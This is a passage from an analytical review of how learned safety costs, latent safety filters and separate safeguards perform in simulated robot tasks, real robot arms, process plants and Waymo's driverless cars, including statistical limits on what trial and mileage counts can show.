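Much of the evidence on learned safety costs comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robots range from the easily steered Point and Car to the four-legged Ant and Doggo. After each step, the simulator gives the agent a reward for progress and a safety cost. The cost is normally 1 if the robot is breaking a limit and 0 otherwise, so the total for an episode is the number of unsafe steps.

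The simulator calculates this cost from the true positions of the robot and the hazards, a signal that a robot in a kitchen doesn't get. The agent has to learn to predict the cost, but it doesn't have to work out what counts as unsafe, so the benchmark doesn't test for errors in the failure set.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, compared seven agents after 5 million training steps. Two of them plan with a world model and a learned cost:

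- SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues published in 2024, extends Dreamer with a safe policy and a planner. The planner considers only plans whose predicted cost is below a fixed limit.
- SPOWL, the new method, extends TD-MPC2. It predicts the average reward and cost of the plans that a safe policy would follow, then looks for plans that are at least as good on both counts. It carries out a plan's first action only if its learned value functions also rate that action as no worse and no less safe than the policy's own.

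Plain TD-MPC2 ignores the cost. The other agents have no world model but try to keep the cost of each episode below a limit, using the Lagrangian method (PPO-Lagrangian), constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO). Each cell in the table gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | CPO, limit 25 | CVPO, limit 25 |
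|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
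| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

TD-MPC2 had the highest reward in every task but also had 34 to 179 unsafe steps per episode. SPOWL reduced the cost by at least 94% in each task. Its reward was 2% lower than TD-MPC2's in PointGoal1 and 70% lower in PointButton1.

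SafeDreamer had no unsafe steps in four tasks, but its reward in those tasks was at most 6.6. A robot that hardly moves rarely meets a hazard, so the number of unsafe steps has to be interpreted together with the reward. SafeDreamer failed to learn on Doggo. It couldn't start collecting data on Ant because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and Ant episodes can end sooner. Latyshev and colleagues write that the agents without world models did learn these two tasks, but in their results those agents had a reward of 0 on Doggo and at most 5.1 on Ant.

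The comparison may understate SafeDreamer's performance. Its developers tested it on camera images, whereas here every agent received lidar readings and measurements of the robot's own body. Stopping at 5 million steps, however, favours agents with world models, which tend to need fewer steps to learn.

### The effect of the cost limit

Lowering the cost limit doesn't reliably make an agent safer. When Latyshev and colleagues reduced PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2, its cost rose in three of the seven tasks. The agent met the lower limit only on Doggo and Ant, where it had learned almost nothing.

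Planners with fixed cost limits also have trouble early in training, when the policy is unsafe and the predicted long-term cost of nearly every plan is therefore high. A strict limit then rejects almost every plan and the agent stops exploring, while a loose limit leads to many more violations. Counting only the cost within the planning horizon avoids the high early estimates but can detect danger too late. It also lets violations accumulate across plans. With a horizon of three steps and a limit of 1 per plan, an episode of 200 steps can contain about 70 violations. SPOWL avoids a fixed limit by comparing each plan with what its current policy would do.

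SPOWL averages the cost predictions of five networks. When Latyshev and colleagues trained on the lowest of the five predictions instead, the agent underestimated costs and committed dangerous violations. Training on the highest made it overestimate costs and perform worse.

Low cost at the end of training also doesn't show whether the agent was safe during training. In PointGoal1, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over training, which comes to about 66,500 unsafe steps. That many are acceptable in simulation but usually not on a real robot.

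### Learning from few violations

An agent can avoid these violations by learning from existing recordings, but recordings from careful operators contain few accidents. To study this case, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all unsafe data from recordings of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The remaining data still included states from which a violation was unavoidable, like the car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall. An agent that treats every recorded state as safe can learn to enter such states. Agents that simply imitated the safe recordings averaged 44 unsafe steps per episode.

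The PROCO method prompts a language model with a written description of the safety limit to produce a cost function that is stricter than the description. It checks the function against up to 100 unsafe examples and the safe recordings. A learned dynamics model then predicts how recorded situations might continue, and the agent learns from the predicted violations which states to avoid.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to FISOR, an existing method for learning from recordings. The average number of unsafe steps per episode fell from 107 to 6. The number of tasks they classed as safe, meaning those that averaged at most 10 unsafe steps per episode, rose from 0 to 15, but only two tasks had an average that rounded to zero. The average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. They also prove that the method recognises doomed states if the model's predictions always include the true next state,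 but they say such accuracy is rare in practice.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model in a similar role for simulated driving. This model rates recorded camera images from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal), and a world model learns to predict the ratings. Training then gives less weight to reward in situations with low ratings.

### Training a robot policy in a video world model

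*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learned safety cost to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A video world model predicts what each movement would look like. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The Lagrangian method then trains the policy to keep the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities below 0.2. This training takes place entirely inside the world model, and the trained policy acts without searching for a plan.

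The safety network learned from simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, as in training, the policy completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best alternative. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks. Averaging the published results for each task gives collisions in 27% of episodes for the *SafeDojo* policy and 29% for SafeVLA. AEGIS, a barrier-function filter, collided in 18.5% of episodes but completed 32% of tasks.

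With obstacles in new positions along the robot's path, the safe success rates were 49.62% and 49.50%. The rounding suggests 50 episodes for each of 16 tasks, in which case the difference is one episode out of 800. SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions in this test.

On real Franka arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks, the *SafeDojo* policy completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 18 without touching it. The real-robot training data included no collisions, so some of what the policy had learned from simulated collisions probably transferred to the real arms.

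The predicted cost was a poor guide to actual safety. In one simulated task, the policy's predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2, but the robot arm still collided in 28% of episodes. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that keeping the predicted cost within budget doesn't establish that the robot meets the real constraint.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the original latent safety filter, LatentSafe, for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe with a formula. In their main test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They built the filter in four steps:

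1. Train a world model. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 a person lifted it and spilled sweets.
2. Train a failure classifier. People marked the images that showed a spill. A small network l(z) learned to give a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failures.
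3. Learn a safety value function in imagination. Starting from recorded images, reinforcement learning tries out actions in the world model and fits V to the equation below.
4. Filter actions. The learned safe policy takes over unless V at the predicted next state is above a threshold, which was 0.3 for the arm.

```
V(z) = (1−γ)·l(z) + γ·min( l(z), max over u of E[V(next z)] )
```

This is the equation for exact reachability when γ = 1 and the world model makes a single prediction. A discount γ below 1 helps the learning converge. If the world model gives several possible futures, the equation averages over them instead of using the worst one, so an unlikely spill counts for less.

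The value function V can give a warning before a visible failure. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe run, V became negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

### Results for the latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested LatentSafe on a simulated car with three state variables, where they could compare it with the exact solution. They started the car from 250 states in which the exact controller can always avoid the obstacle. LatentSafe's safe policy, working from images, avoided it in 240. A policy trained the same way on the true state avoided it in 246, so most of LatentSafe's failures came from learning from images and the rest from approximating V.

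In the block task, the unfiltered policy toppled a red block in 18 of 50 trials, even though its training had penalised this. LatentSafe reduced the number to 10, though with so few trials the reduction could partly be due to chance. A filter based on expected risk was very sensitive to its threshold. It allowed failures in 28% of trials at one setting and 22% at a stricter one, but the stricter setting left 70% of trials unfinished.

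For the real bag, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four trials, only one sweet fell out. The filter clearly helped, but 4 spills in 15 trials is compatible with a true spill rate from 8% to 55%.

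The researchers also replayed a known unsafe movement under new conditions. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. They suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model couldn't predict how they would move. The filter can only avoid failures that its world model can predict, so some of the training data must show failures.

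### Constraints given as an image

LatentSafe has to learn a new value function for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of the unwanted outcome, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. A small network converts latent states so that their similarity reflects what matters for the task, here the positions of the objects. A state counts as a failure if it is too similar to the user's image. Training uses random images from the recordings in place of the user's image, so a single value function learns to handle many constraints.

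Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold so that, under the usual assumption of exchangeability, a pair of images that a user would call similar is classified as similar with probability at least 1−α. Agrawal and colleagues note that this guarantee covers the similarity measure but not V, whose errors they assume to be small. In their simulated car test, α was 0.005, so the guaranteed probability was at least 99.5%. The safe policy still failed from 7.6% of the starting states in which safety was possible. A filter trained for one fixed constraint failed from 9.2%, so the added flexibility did not make the filter less safe.

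*AnySafe* tested its filter on a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, replaying 30 recorded movements towards forbidden positions. With the filter, the objects came closer than the permitted distance in fewer than 2% of states. Three filters trained for fixed regions did worse, and in a separate test they missed a forbidden position that lay between two of the regions. The *AnySafe* filter was designed only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

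### Why latent value functions make poor barriers

LatentSafe switches abruptly to a safe policy that does not account for the task. A barrier filter could instead make the smallest change to the action that satisfies a condition such as V(next state) ≥ 0.9·V(current state). An exact V would be a valid barrier, but in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found two reasons why learned latent barriers work badly.

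The first problem comes from the classifier, whose output is almost the same positive number for every safe state and drops suddenly at a failure. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop and decides every 0.1 s. If l is the distance to the wall, V is 50 at 90 m and 10 at 50 m, and the barrier condition requires some braking from 60 m onwards. If l is instead 1 before a collision and −1 after it, V is 1 at both distances. The condition then permits full speed until 42 m, so the filter switches abruptly from no braking to full braking, and a small error in V leaves no room to stop.

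The paper proves that, under certain conditions, V can't be much steeper than l, so a smooth l is enough to make V smooth. A steep l doesn't always make V steep. To smooth l, the paper adds a training penalty that keeps its slope close to a chosen value between safe and failed examples, which requires no extra labels. In a simulated car task, the largest change in l between consecutive steps fell by 86%.

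The second problem is that V learns mostly from the safe policy's actions, but a barrier filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy. Half of the imagined training runs therefore came from a task policy. In a test on the real arm, a version trained without these runs behaved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

In the simulated car task, the new barrier filter, LatentCBF, changed the task policy's actions by 1.1 on average, 45% less than a switching filter with the same V. Part of this difference arises because smoothing raised the switching filter's average change from 1.5 to 2.0. Smoothing reduced the barrier filter's average change only from 1.3 to 1.1.

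The benefit was clearer on the real arm, again with a bag of Skittles. The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so this test shows that LatentCBF got more done but not that it was safer. The researchers say they cannot give a formal guarantee because they rely on learned components.

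### What the trial counts can establish

The designs are hard to rank, because each group counted different failures under different conditions.

| Design | What counts as a failure | Tests | Difference from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL (Latyshev and colleagues) | An unsafe step, according to the simulator | Seven simulated tasks | None intended | 0.3 to 5.4 per episode |
| PROCO with FISOR (Xue and colleagues) | An unsafe step, according to the simulator | 17 simulated tasks, 20 episodes for each of three training runs | Training data contained no violations | 6 per episode on average |
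| *SafeDojo* | Touching the obstacle or not finishing | 50 real trials | Collision data came only from simulation | 15 of 50 |
| LatentSafe (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy) | Spilling any sweets | 15 real trials | Same type of bag; other bags tested separately | 4 of 15 |
| *AnySafe* (Agrawal and colleagues) | Objects too close to a forbidden position | 30 replayed movements | Constraint chosen after training | Under 2% of states |
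| LatentCBF (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues) | Spilling any sweets | 60 real trials | Three chosen starting positions | 0 of 60 |

Even the best of these results is weak evidence about rare failures. If the 60 LatentCBF trials had been random draws from normal use, they would show with 95% confidence that the spill rate is at most about 5%, which still allows five spills a day for a robot that lifts 100 bags a day. But the researchers chose the three starting positions to produce particular behaviour, so this limit doesn't carry over to other positions.

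SPOWL's average costs give little assurance about whole episodes either. If the true average were 0.3 per episode, as measured on Doggo, up to 30% of episodes could include an unsafe step. The averages in the other six tasks were 1 or more, at which level every episode could include one.

More trials would tighten these limits, but only for the conditions tested. For example, even thousands of successful LatentSafe trials with Skittles would not have ruled out spills with M&M's.

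## Evidence from process plants and driverless cars in use

Process plants and driverless cars have far longer operating records than laboratory robots. Plants have used MPC for decades, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In both cases the planner works alongside other safeguards, so the records reflect the performance of the whole system, not just the planner's cost function.

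### Soft limits and separate shutdown systems in plants

Qin and Badgwell, who have surveyed industrial MPC since the 1990s, list preventing violations of input and output limits as its first objective. Plants usually treat input limits as hard, because a valve can't open beyond 100%, and output limits, such as a maximum temperature, as soft. The controller for a simulated stirred-tank reactor in *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Monte Carlo Simulation and Controller Matching* (2022) follows this pattern and puts a linear and a quadratic penalty on every output violation.

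*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that infeasibility can arise after a disturbance or when a linear model misrepresents a nonlinear plant. Soft limits help to avoid this. They are also often good enough, because an output limit may only mark the desired operating range, according to *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021).

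Protection against explosions and toxic releases comes from other layers, including a safety instrumented system, which normally has its own sensors, logic and valves. The international standard IEC 61511 covers the design of these systems in the process industries. Suppose MPC is set to keep a reactor below 180 °C, and the safety instrumented system shuts the feed valve if the temperature reaches 200 °C. The safety system doesn't optimise anything, so no saving in energy or time can outweigh its limit. Errors in the controller's cost function, model or state estimate don't affect the shutdown if the two systems share no sensors or valves.

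IEC 61511 grades safety functions by how often they fail when the plant needs them. At safety integrity level 2, a function may fail on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands. The standard lets engineers claim much less for an ordinary control system that was not built to it. They may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. If they count it as a protection layer, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The same limits would apply to a learned cost function, however well it performed in tests.

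The controller's cost function still affects how often the plant needs its safety system. If the reactor reaches 200 °C once in 11 years and the shutdown system fails one time in 200 when needed, the reactor overheats uncontrollably about once in 2,200 years. If engineers then install a learned cost function that favours higher output, and the reactor reaches 200 °C once a year, it overheats uncontrollably about once in 200 years with the same shutdown system.

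This division of labour works because a few thermometers and pressure gauges can detect the danger, and stopping the feed usually makes the plant safe. Cars often lack both advantages, since no gauge detects a closed lane and stopping on a freeway creates a new danger.

### What Waymo's cars learn and what checks them

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that uses trained networks at every stage from sensors to trajectory. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

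Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Another model, the Critic, reviews simulated and real driving and flags poor behaviour. Unlike the critic in LeCun's design, which predicts future costs for a planner, Waymo's Critic evaluates driving that has already happened.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer in the car that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The post calls this layer a "hard backstop" for plans that would break a limit or risk a collision. Its role resembles that of a safety filter, but Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, and these two posts give neither a proof nor an error rate for it. Neither post mentions a cost that the car minimises on the road, so Waymo's record is evidence about learned planning checked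 by a separate layer, and only indirect evidence about learned costs.

The checking layer is also less independent than a plant's shutdown system. In the 2025 description, the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and validation uses objects and road features extracted by the same model. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory in one of every 1,000 difficult situations, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these trajectories. If the errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a million such situations. If a tenth of the planner's errors come from a misperception that also makes the checker miss the danger, one gets through about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

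Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. His view carries some weight because Waymo has tested such systems, but the company has a commercial interest in a standard that favours its own design.

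### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the parts of five metropolitan areas where it operates. Over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes and 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 and 58. If the human rates are correct, chance alone can't explain either difference. Even with only three crashes involving serious or fatal injuries, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in such crashes runs from about 85% to 99%.

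The human rate is an estimate, because police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between the two rates.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large reduction. Over roughly 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% difference. The results for individual cities are less consistent. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found its smallest reduction, 35%, in San Francisco, where Waymo's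 own analysis finds its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. The studies cover different mileages and count different crashes, and the gap shows how much a figure for one city can depend on such choices.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes where they would have had 169. In some of the front-to-rear crashes, another driver may have run into a Waymo, which better planning can't always prevent.

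An average over all miles can hide much larger risks in particular conditions. For example, an overall rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles could combine a rate of 0.5 on 99% of miles with a rate of 17.5 on the remaining 1%. Popov, a researcher at City St George's, University of London, therefore models the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile separately for each driving condition, and includes uncertainty about how often each occurs.

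The crash rate for the complete car also doesn't show which component prevented the crashes. Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and a checking layer. They are designed to obey speed limits, and they can ask remote staff for help. To measure what the checking layer contributes, engineers could replay recorded situations in simulation with the layer switched off and count the additional collisions.

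### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. It therefore provides no evidence about the driving that led California to restrict the company in November 2026.

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents, beginning in the spring, involving closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled about 4,000 vehicles, made changes and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

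On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

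Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closures, so a crash record would not have included these incidents even if it covered freeways. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone has still failed to avoid a dangerous state, but crash rates alone would reveal this problem only after someone was hurt.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car obeyed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had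 finished updating the software for such situations on November 6.

These accounts don't identify which component failed. In the construction zones, the encoder may have missed the closure, or the planner may have given it too little weight. In either case, the checking layer didn't block the trajectory. If the encoder missed the closure, even a hard constraint against entering closed lanes wouldn't have helped.

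The incidents also show that repairs are hard to confirm. The cars entered closures again after the changes that followed the spring incidents. Similarly, Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the update.

### How many miles rare events require

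Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. If there are no failures, the calculation is the 3/n rule, with n counted in miles instead of runs. The human fatality rate in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a fatality. Each figure in the table assumes 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

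| What the test should show | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Waymo's 271 million miles are above every figure in the injury column but below every figure in the fatality column. One death would raise the first fatality figure from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate claim about fatalities, and counts them in the category "serious injuries or worse".

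Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below the human rate, demonstrating the improvement with the same confidence and power would take about 580 million miles by an exact calculation, roughly twice Waymo's total in June. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total through March at just over 220 million miles, so the cars were adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, driving the 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years.

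These calculations also assume that the failure rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo's analysis combines all software releases because dividing the data would leave too few miles for each.

Suppose Waymo released new software every month, and the cars drove 17 million miles with each version. At the human rate, each version would be involved in an average of 0.19 deaths. A version ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 16% chance of being involved in no deaths that month. A long and excellent record is therefore weak evidence about whether the newest version has a rare, deadly fault, unless other evidence shows that this version resembles the old ones.

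*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian method that combines operating miles with prior knowledge, such as evidence from design and verification, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that some reliability targets are too high to verify in practice. For a driverless car, a proof about the checking layer could provide some of the prior knowledge, but only for hazards that the car perceives correctly.

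### What assurance standards ask

Three documents deal with the safety of driverless cars or their learned components:

- **ISO 21448 (2022)** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate. A car that drives into a closed lane with every sensor and computer working is an example. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, test the known ones, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They also have to monitor the system in use.
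- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It asks for safety requirements for the component, suitable training and test data, evidence that the component meets its requirements, and monitoring after release.
- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole product is acceptably safe. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in use that can reveal false assumptions in the argument.

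None of the three prescribes an architecture. They neither approve nor specifically prohibit a learned cost as the only safeguard, so a developer could in principle try to justify one. The safety case would have to show that the cost stays high enough for every dangerous plan the optimiser might find, including plans in untested situations.

Waymo also uses a safety case and evaluates each new software version against acceptance criteria before release. Its crash statistics provide a check on that process after deployment. The freeway closures were failures of the same process, since the changed software had passed Waymo's evaluation before the rides resumed.
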